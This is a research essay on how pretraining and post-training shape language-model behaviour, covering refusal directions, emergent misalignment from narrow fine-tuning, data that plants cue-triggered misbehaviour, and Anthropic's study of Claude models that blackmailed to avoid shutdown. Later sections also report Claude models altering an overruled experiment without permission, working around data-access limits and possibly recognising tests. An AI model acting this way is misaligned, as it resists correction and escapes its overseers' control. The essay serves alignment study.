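Post-training can also do more than connect recognition to refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with full safety training produced far fewer harmful answers even when they did not explicitly refuse. A Mistral model trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training did not show this cleanly. It either gave harmful answers or lost much of its general usefulness. The researchers conclude that safety training first installs a "refusal gate"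 and then separates harmful from harmless writing at a deeper level.

The two-step account therefore explains most of the apparent conflict, but the two steps don't correspond exactly to the stages of training. Pretraining seems to provide much of the ability to recognise harm, along with a weak, unreliable tendency to refuse. Post-training makes refusal reliable, changes the internal signal that triggers it and, in some models, also makes harmful answers less likely in other ways.

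### Was the Assistant there before post-training?

Refusal is only one part of an assistant's behaviour. Under the persona selection model, post-training refines a character that the base model could already play, so the base model's activity should contain some trace of that character.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one. They had three tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different descriptions of each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the answers that played the role well enough. They also recorded its activity when it answered the same questions as itself, and defined

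Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across the other roles.

This axis nearly matched the direction along which the roles varied most. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were close to the Assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other end. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

The axis also affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed the tuned models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that had cast them as harmful characters. A model's position on the axis doesn't fully determine how it will behave, though. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

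To find out whether the axis predates post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. Because base models don't reliably answer questions, they had the models complete openings such as "My job is to". As they pushed harder towards the Assistant's end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. After "I would describe myself as", the models listed more traits like friendliness and kindness. So the direction already represented a helpful human being in the base models. Lu and colleagues think the association with being an AI came later.

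They also report that the main directions of variation between roles were nearly identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma. But in this test, the base model processed answers that the tuned model had written instead of writing its own. The result therefore shows that a base model can register the differences between those characters when it reads them, but not that it would have played them in the same way.

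Marks and colleagues write that the same axis exists in the base models, which goes slightly beyond what these experiments show. Their claim that post-training makes use of human characters from the pretraining text is better supported. Even so, finding the Assistant's personality in a base model would not show that its refusals are there too. Zhong and Li measured the cosine similarity between the Assistant Axis and the refusal direction in two tuned models, and got −0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The two directions are almost unrelated, so they could have different origins.

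### Old features in new models

Marks and colleagues cite broader evidence that post-trained models reuse what they learned in pretraining. Much of it comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's activity into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the post-trained version, which suggests most features still represent the same things.

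Some of the shared features influence good and bad behaviour. In a 2025 study described by Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the bad behaviour more strongly than any other they found. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents, so the fine-tuning had apparently strengthened an existing type of character. In another 2025 study, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions for traits such as "evil". They could break the "evil" direction down into features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which were active on pretraining text about those subjects.

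This evidence probably makes reuse look more common than it is. An autoencoder trained on a base model can only describe activity in terms of the base model's features. Anything that post-training added would end up in the part of the activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and even a small part can matter a great deal to behaviour. Marks and colleagues also worry that reused features may be easier for people to interpret than features built during post-training. Researchers would then find mostly reused features because they can recognise them more easily.

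### Where a representation came from

Finding a mediator in a finished model shows what the model uses now. If the base model has the same representation, the representation formed before post-training, but this doesn't show which part of pretraining produced it.

Base models' refusals are a good example. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 learned from text collected after ChatGPT's release, when chatbot transcripts had begun to spread across the web. Their base versions often refuse in a chatbot's style, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that they may have learned this from such transcripts. If so, a refusal that seems to come from pretraining comes partly from another company's post-training. Developers' choices about data may also contribute. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's corpus, and the developers of Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included synthetic text and instruction data in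 its pretraining.

Chatbot transcripts can't fully explain the refusals, because LLaMA 1, whose web text predates ChatGPT, refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B refused 13% in a later check, reported in the comments on Kissane and colleagues' article. These models may have learned from ordinary writing that assistants sometimes refuse requests. Testing that would require changing the corpus and retraining the model, because patching can't reveal which documents a representation came from.

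### Backup parts and better places to intervene

Patching can also understate how much a part matters. Disabling one part may change little because another makes up for it, as can happen with two training stages that can each produce refusals. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant.

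Researchers can make the opposite mistake when they add something to a network. If adding a direction makes a model refuse a request for yoga tips, the direction is enough to cause a refusal. This doesn't show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on that direction, because they might have another cause. Researchers need to test what the model does both with and without a representation, and the example at the start of this section shows that the two tests can give different percentages.

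The place where a behaviour is found is also not always the best place to change it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to choose which layers to edit when altering a fact in a model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether edits worked better in the layers that patching had picked out. They found that editing some layers worked much better than editing others, but the patching results hardly helped predict which.

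Later work has not produced a simple rule. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) got more robust edits when they targeted the parts of a network that look facts up. They had identified these parts by studying how the mechanism works, not only by measuring effects on the output. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in which a well-chosen edit to randomly selected parts worked as well as retraining the whole model, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the behaviour was located in the edited part.

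Lu and colleagues also had to search for the best layers to intervene on. They did most of their analysis of the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of each model. To prevent harmful answers, they stopped a model's activity from drifting too far from the Assistant's end of the axis, and they tested this at many depths. In Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, the best results came from layers 46 to 53. With the best settings, harmful answers to the role-play prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on the tests they used.

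## Test whether the explanation survives further training

Developers often train a finished assistant further, for example when a hospital fine-tunes it on medical notes or a software company fine-tunes it on its own code. A correct explanation of the assistant's good behaviour may then stop being useful, because the cause it names may produce that behaviour only under the conditions that existed before the new training.

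A causal relation is stable to the degree that it continues to hold when other conditions change. Suppose training on examples of refusals raises a model's refusal rate by 40 points. The relation is fairly stable if the same examples would have about the same effect on other base models and the gain remains after the model is trained to draft contracts. If the gain disappears after that training, the examples still caused the earlier increase, but they had that effect only under a narrow range of background conditions.

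Woodward considers a related idea, robust sufficiency, as one reason people might single out a cause. A factor is robustly sufficient if it would bring about the outcome in a wide range of circumstances. In his example, the malnutrition comes closer to this than the infection does, because the same infection might not have killed a healthy person.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether to call post-training "the cause". But if they disagree about whether a model will still refuse harmful requests after it is trained to draft contracts, one of them is wrong, and a company that relies on the wrong prediction may release an unsafe product. For example, Maini and colleagues' safety tuning worked on both of their models, but the model with safety pretraining kept much more of the effect after further training on school mathematics.

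### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment is an example of good behaviour that does not survive further training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is probably the better guide to how the model usually behaved.

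Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect by training GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme among its suggestions. Training on correct answers about the same subjects did not have this effect.

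The effect also appears in smaller open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four of them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports. These studies used different questions and judges, so small differences between the rates mean little.

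Insecure code has less consistent effects. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points, but most of their open models did not show the effect reliably. Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on both versions of the code. The insecure version led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5% to 8.0%, so the educational framing did not reduce misalignment in this model.

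Fine-tuning on the same examples can leave a model's good behaviour largely intact or damage it badly, depending on when the developer stops. Schreiber and Goldstein saved versions of their open models throughout training and looked for the last one that showed no significant emergent misalignment. In the seven runs where emergent misalignment appeared, the models had by then learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of the seven, stopping at that point kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

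### Did fine-tuning create the misbehaviour or select it?

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples undoes the effects of a much larger training process. Under the persona selection model, the examples may only make the Assistant more like a malicious or careless character that the model could already play, so the result might not show that fine-tuning is powerful.

Several results from Wang and colleagues fit this second reading. When they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, it became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example. They suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes referred to a character other than ChatGPT,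 such as a "bad boy persona". In another experiment, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment that GPT-4o had learned from insecure code.

They also tested a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version, so safety training gave no clear protection here. It did seem to help in the reinforcement learning experiments, where models without it became substantially more misaligned.

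Nadaf looked for the representation before any harmful training. He ran the same answers through Qwen2.5 twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in the model's internal activity. When these directions were removed throughout harmful fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the original directions to the model without harmful fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

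So the harmful training seems to have used something the model already had. But Nadaf started from a post-trained model, so the representation could have come from post-training rather than pretraining. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The zero may therefore partly reflect that the model learned little from the harmful examples, and not only that its learning stayed narrow.

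Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the representations to pretraining text. They found internal features that could cause misalignment, then searched a million web documents for text that activated them. Many of the documents were about villains and domination. Their models' pretraining data is not public, so they used a different corpus.

Fine-tuning models on the documents themselves did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material caused it. Material about villains was therefore not enough by itself, and either the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text made a difference. Under the persona selection model, the format could matter because a story about a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is one.

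The two readings are compatible. Harmful fine-tuning explains why a model behaves worse than it did before, even if the fine-tuning works by selecting an existing character. The size of this change does not mean that pretraining contributed nothing.

### What inoculation prompting adds

Inoculation prompting also supports the selection reading. Developers who have to train a model on examples of bad behaviour add an instruction that asks for that behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Schreiber and Goldstein report that in one earlier study this method cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

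The model trains on the same answers with or without the instruction, so the answers alone can't explain the difference. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what each example implies about the Assistant, since writing a security flaw on request isn't a sign of malice.

But inoculated models still learn the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they rarely show it under ordinary prompts, but that the prompt "You are evil" easily brings it back. Telling the model that it writes insecure code does too, to some degree. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would see that inoculation had worked for those, and might wrongly expect it to work for every prompt.

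### Two tests of the same pretraining

If pretraining supplies the characters that fine-tuning selects from, better pretraining might make a model harder to corrupt. Tice and colleagues tested this on their four models, including the one whose misalignment rate was so low because its pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI. They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

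All four models became broadly misaligned after each kind of training, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After the financial training, the model with the alignment documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The documents had lowered its misalignment rate, but they did not protect it from this kind of fine-tuning.

This result doesn't refute the persona selection model. In the model's strict version, training multiplies the odds between characters. Suppose one AI model starts with odds of 99:1 in favour of a careful character over a careless one, and another starts at 1:1. If the careless character is a million times as likely to produce the harmful training examples, the odds become about 1:10,000 and 1:1,000,000. Both AI models would then behave carelessly almost all the time, and the effect of their different pretraining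 would be invisible. Real models give misaligned answers much less often than this, so the strict version can't be quite right, but it shows how strong fine-tuning could hide a real difference.

The result counts against the hope that removing stories about bad AI would be enough to prevent misalignment. The model with filtered pretraining was trained on very little text about AI, and it also became misaligned. The filter targeted text about AI and other non-human minds, so the corpus presumably still contained many human villains.

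Tice and colleagues also trained the finished models further on harmless data, about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Misalignment rates generally stayed where they had been at the end of post-training, so the benefit of the alignment documents remained.

The most informative case is the model trained on text about misaligned AI, because post-training had improved its behaviour a great deal and there was much to reverse. It did not return to its old behaviour. The unfiltered model had barely improved, so there was little to reverse. The test was fairly mild, because the questions came from the models' own midtraining data and the Python exercises came from Olmo 3's post-training data.

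The alignment documents' effect was therefore stable under this harmless training but unstable under narrow harmful training, so researchers who claim that good behaviour "survives further training" need to specify which training they mean.

### Do models return to their pretrained tendencies?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, predict that further training will tend to undo post-training first. They call this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats training as data compression, since a model that predicts a dataset well can be used to store it in fewer bits. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset changes roughly in proportion to

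1 / (size of that dataset).

If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, further training should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining corpus. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Their derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model compresses all the datasets together, although developers train on them one after another.

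Ji and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which they interpret as a return to pretrained behaviour. The early decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

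In another test, they saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They trained later versions on the earlier ones' answers, and earlier versions on the later ones' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is weaker evidence for a pull towards pretraining, because the later version had already trained on all the data that shaped the earlier one, and that alone might make the earlier answers easier to learn.

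*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory, and argues that the examples most at odds with an aligned model's predictions do the most to trigger reversion. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of the rebound. In a simplified case, they describe the force as

rebound = −a × A + (1 − a) × B,

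where a is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. A measures how narrow its range of aligned answers is, and B does the same for misaligned answers. If A and B are both 0.5, the rebound is −0.4 for a model that gives aligned answers 90% of the time and +0.4 for one that gives them 10% of the time. The content of the new training data adds a separate force, which can strengthen or outweigh the rebound.

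Pretraining does not appear in this formula. A strongly misaligned model should rebound towards good behaviour just as a strongly aligned one rebounds away from it, and Huang and colleagues found reversals in both directions. They also found that a model whose safety had been weakened by later training relearned safe behaviour faster than it had first learned it. A simple return to the pretrained state would not explain this, because relearning should then have taken about as much training as before. Their derivation assumes that the way one example affects the model's other answers stays roughly the same during fine-tuning.

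Tice and colleagues saw no sign of elasticity in their test with harmless data, so developers can't assume that every kind of further training will return a model to its pretrained tendencies. This doesn't contradict Ji and colleagues' experiments, which used unsafe examples to push the models back.

### Data that has an effect only alongside other data

The rest of the training data can also determine whether a set of examples has any effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied examples linked to an unwanted behaviour that had little or no effect on a model trained on them alone. When they added clean examples of a similar kind, the model learned the behaviour, but showed it mainly when a prompt contained a cue from the original examples.

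In one of the experiments, the cue was an inoculation prompt, an instruction that developers add to limit bad behaviour. Adding clean data raised the share of misaligned answers under that prompt from about 7% to about 16%, while the share under an ordinary prompt hardly changed. An inoculation prompt can therefore become a trigger for bad behaviour.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean data works by providing a contrast. In the original examples, the task and the cue always occur together, so the model can associate the behaviour with the task and ignore the cue. The clean examples contain the same task without the cue or the behaviour, which leaves the cue as the better predictor. A simple statistical model reproduces the general pattern, but not every result. Most experiments used two small language models and trained only a small added set of parameters, so nobody knows whether the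 effect occurs in pretraining or in full fine-tuning of large models.

A developer who tested the original examples alone would conclude that they were harmless, and one who inspected the clean examples would also find nothing wrong. The behaviour comes from an interaction between the two sets of examples. To find it, the developer would have to train on the whole mixture and then test the model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

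## A worked example: why Claude models stopped blackmailing in tests

In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, one of its most capable models at the time, often used blackmail to avoid being shut down during a test. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out that October, has scored zero for blackmail on the same test. Anthropic has published an explanation of why the models blackmailed and what stopped them, with enough detail for outsiders to check much of the reasoning.

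### The 2025 tests

The best-known test puts a model in control of the email system at Summit Bridge, a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown, or it can threaten to expose the affair, since it can send messages without anyone's approval.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI*, 2026). These figures don't show how often the models would blackmail in ordinary use, because Anthropic had set up the tests to limit the models' choices (Fortune, 2025).

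Nothing peculiar to Anthropic's training can explain why models from five companies did the same thing. But this comparison doesn't identify the cause, because the companies may have trained on similar web text and also had similar weaknesses in their safety training.

Such tests define blackmail narrowly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) counts a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will leak the information unless they comply. Considering blackmail doesn't count, and neither does reporting the person to someone else. Under rules like these, a model could score zero and still misuse what it had read.

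### Three explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the behaviour of the Claude 4 models:

1. Safety training had accidentally rewarded it.
2. Other training, meant to improve the models' abilities, had encouraged it.
3. Safety training had a gap, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

They conclude that the gap in safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chat without software tools, but in the blackmail test the model works alone with tools. They suggest that the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it predicts an AI in such a story would do.

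Kutasov and colleagues got some of their evidence by changing the AI's name. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called it Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. Its misalignment rate was still quite high as Claude. They think safety training had shaped the Claude character, and that the model partly lost the benefit when it played someone else.

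The model's training was the same under every name, so the name explains the difference. But web text also describes Claude as a helpful assistant, so the name might have helped even without safety training. Researchers could check by running the same test on the base model. If the name made as much difference there, safety training would not be the reason the name matters.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, describes a test of whether safety training had rewarded the behaviour. Researchers gave a smaller Claude model a reduced version of post-training that concentrated on safety data. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. If the safety data had been rewarding the behaviour, the rate should have risen.

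The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misalignment also fell during their reinforcement learning experiments, but those experiments used tasks designed to make the model harmless, so we can't infer from them what training on code or mathematics would have done. A better test would be to train the model on those subjects alone and measure blackmail before and after.

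OpenAI ran a similar experiment for *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), training a model like o4-mini on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. During reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour improved on every chat test except the one for blackmail. That lack of improvement is not evidence that the training caused blackmail, and Claude might respond differently, so the second explanation remains open.

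### What lowered the rate

Most of the experiments on chat data started from Claude Sonnet 4, which had an average misalignment rate of 22% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row of the table instead gives the rate for blackmail alone, from an experiment that started with a base model with only light chat training.

| Added training | Rate without it | Rate with it |
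|---|---|---|
| Good choices in similar scenarios (30 million tokens) | 22% | 15% |
| Good choices with ethical reasoning (30 million tokens) | 22% | About 3% |
| Good choices with ethical reasoning (85 million tokens) | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice on users' ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, and stories | 65% | 19% |

For the first row, the researchers wrote scenarios much like the tests, collected Claude's responses and kept about 10,000 in which it behaved well. Training on these helped surprisingly little, possibly because the model had written the responses itself. They mostly showed it behaving as it usually did already.

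The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets of responses, but it discussed its ethical obligations more in the new ones. Training on the new responses brought the rate down to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 responses, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone.

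Training also worked better when the prompt told the model to "stop at nothing" and the response was good anyway. This is the opposite of inoculation prompting, since a good response to a request for bad behaviour is strong evidence about a character.

In the advice dialogues, the user faces the dilemma and Claude advises them. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number and suggests who should be involved in the decision. Three million tokens of such dialogues worked about as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

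For the last row, the researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. They wrote many of these in the style of web pages, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and added stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. The researchers then gave the same light chat training to this model and to one that had not been trained on the documents. In a related experiment, the blackmail rate was still falling as they increased the documents to 350 million tokens.

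The improvements also lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and gave each the same reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead.

They describe the documents as interacting "positively" with reinforcement learning, but a lead that stayed the same size would only mean that the two effects add up. The design also lacks a version with the high-quality chat data but without the constitution documents. Three of the four versions had the documents, and two of those also had the chat data, so the experiment can't show how much the documents add once a model has that chat data.

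### Missing training as a cause

Kutasov and colleagues' preferred explanation combines two kinds of factor. The tendency from pretraining is a standing condition, present in every model built on the same base. The gap in safety training is an omission by the developers.

An omission can count as a cause. If a sprinkler would have put out a fire, the destruction of the house depends on the sprinkler's absence just as it depends on the match, even though a missing sprinkler can't start a fire.

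Either factor can correctly explain the blackmail, depending on which models we compare. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often than the same model after training on advice dialogues. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the lack of training on those dialogues explains the difference. In another comparison, one lightly trained model blackmailed in 65% of cases and another in 19%. Both had the same chat training, so the difference came from what each had learned from documents before chat training.

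We could also ask why a model that behaves well in chat would blackmail someone when it has tools. Its pretraining is the same in both settings. A gap in safety training could explain the difference, but so could the shutdown, the secret and the strong goal that the test adds. A fair comparison would present the same dilemma with and without tools.

Another difficulty is that the misbehaviour depended on many omissions. Adding advice dialogues, constitution documents or stories about good AI lowers the rate of misbehaviour, so the absence of each mattered. People tend to name an omission as a cause only when they expected the missing thing, such as the watering a neighbour had promised to do.

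Kutasov and colleagues name safety training with tools as the omission, but their results don't single it out. The advice dialogues nearly eliminated the misbehaviour, although they involved no tool use either. Adding tools to existing safety tasks brought a "small but significant" improvement, but the researchers had also made the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) more varied at the same time. There is strong evidence that Claude 4's safety training lacked something useful, but much weaker evidence that tool use was the main thing missing.

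### Where the tendency came from

We can't infer what caused a problem just because a remedy works. A sprinkler can put out a fire whether a match or faulty wiring started it. Similarly, stories about good AI might reduce blackmail even if stories about evil AI played no part in causing it.

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. In a post on X, Anthropic was more specific, and said it believed the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* objects that the research is only vaguely related to this claim. ("Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence.)

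The objection is fair, because Claude could have learned about blackmail from stories and news about people, or followed the hints in the scenario, where a looming shutdown and a secret affair suggest an obvious plot. To test Anthropic's claim, researchers would have to replace the text about evil AI in the pretraining corpus with other text and train the model again. Tice and colleagues lowered a much smaller model's misalignment rate by filtering its training text, but the filter also removed ordinary writing about AI, and they measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions.

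OpenAI's experiment complicates the explanation. The researchers trained one version of their model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. The version trained on documents about well-behaved AI did best on the blackmail test, but the one trained on documents about misaligned AI also did substantially better than the one trained on neither.

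If reading about bad AI simply made models behave badly, that version should have done worst. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make misalignment more noticeable to the model, or help it recognise a test. These documents also give the AI's reasons for avoiding the other option, which a film about a murderous computer may not do. The result doesn't rule out science fiction as a cause, but it shows that the amount of text about bad AI is a poor predictor of blackmail.

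### One step and a 19-fold reduction

Claude wrote the advice dialogues in six steps. It divided the constitution into sections, invented dilemmas, drafted the users' questions, and improved those questions. It then answered them under instructions to follow the constitution, and rewrote each answer using the relevant section.

Skipping the step that improved the questions raised the misalignment rate to 2%, a change within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewriting step raised it to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues write that this single step "accounts for a 19x reduction".

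Rewriting clearly mattered a great deal when the other steps were in place. It accounted for 18 of the 21 percentage points between Claude Sonnet 4's original 22% and the final rate of about 1%. But the "19x" figure is sensitive to small changes in the final rate, because it divides by that rate. If the final rate were 0.5%, the same step would account for a 38-fold reduction. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the final rate as zero, in which case there would be no ratio.

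A single ablation also can't show whether rewriting would have worked without the other steps. Its effect might have depended on the instruction to follow the constitution, which shaped the answers that Claude then rewrote. The researchers didn't report results for rewriting without that instruction, or for answers produced with neither the instruction nor rewriting. The table fills in those missing cases with two sets of invented values, both consistent with what the researchers measured.

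| How Claude produced the answers | Measured rate | If rewriting is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and rewriting | About 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Instruction only | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Rewriting only | Not reported | 1% | 19% |
| Neither | Not reported | 19% | 19% |

If rewriting is enough, its Shapley share of the improvement is 18 points and the instruction's is 0. If both are needed, each gets 9 points. The reported ablation is consistent with both possibilities. Two more sets of advice dialogues, each with about 3 million tokens, would be enough to tell which is true for these two steps. Including the other four steps would require many more combinations.

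They would also need to find out which part of rewriting helps. They could have Claude rewrite some answers without seeing the constitution. If those worked just as well, the benefit would come from making a second draft, not from the constitution.

The rewriting step also complicates the comparison between 3 million tokens of advice and 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues treat the advice dialogues as more efficient training, but without the rewriting, the dialogues lowered the rate only from 22% to 19%. The scenario responses were generated with an added instruction, and the researchers don't describe rewriting them afterward. Rewriting them against the constitution might make that training more efficient too, so the 28-fold difference may come more from the rewriting than from the subject of the dialogues.

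### Why the newer models score zero

The experiments show that several kinds of training can reduce blackmail, but not which of them brought the blackmail rate to zero in each released model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first to reach zero, and Kutasov and colleagues disclose that it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test, which no other released Claude model had done. Anthropic applied the other methods to every model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so the zero rate may have different causes in different models.

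Training on similar scenarios also seems to have had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Even for Opus 4.5, the improvement can't all be attributed to the methods in the paper, because Anthropic made other changes to its training data, tasks and rewards at the same time.

The newer models may also recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario, so those models can't have read about it, but they could still have found it suspicious. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's internal activity into text. In runs where Claude chose not to blackmail and never mentioned a test, the text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

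The method sometimes produces false statements, and a model that suspects it is being tested might behave just as well in a real situation. To find out whether suspicion contributes to the zero blackmail rate, researchers could suppress it inside the network and see whether the model blackmails again.

New scenarios have exposed other problems. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model works at a fictional AI company that has overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done. Claude Opus 4.7 intervened in 2 runs. These figures are not a fair ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by trying them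 on Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that, outside such simulations, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and worked around restrictions on access to data. These cases had minimal impact, but they show that the zero blackmail rate covers only one kind of misbehaviour.

Nearly all the evidence about Claude's training comes from its developer, Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that it fixed the problem. Only Anthropic can retrain Claude's base models to make the missing comparisons. It did publish some unflattering results, including the gap in its safety training. Other companies can try similar methods on their own models. OpenAI did, but its documents were different from Anthropic's and had no clear effect in its tests with tools.

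### What the news reports left out

When the research came out in May 2026, many news reports named stories about evil AI as the cause. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, wrote that Anthropic thought fictional stories online were the reason. Rogelberg (2026), in *Maybe me too*, and Bölling, in *Anthropic finds answer*, named internet text. All three described the new training that Anthropic used to fix the problem, but none explained that the earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They reported a background condition but left out this gap in the training, which *Teaching Claude Why* presents as a central part of the answer.

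Anthropic encouraged this in its own post on X by mentioning internet text first. But it went on to say that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse" and "also wasn't making it better". Palat, in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, quoted that part and described the gap, so a news report could cover both factors.

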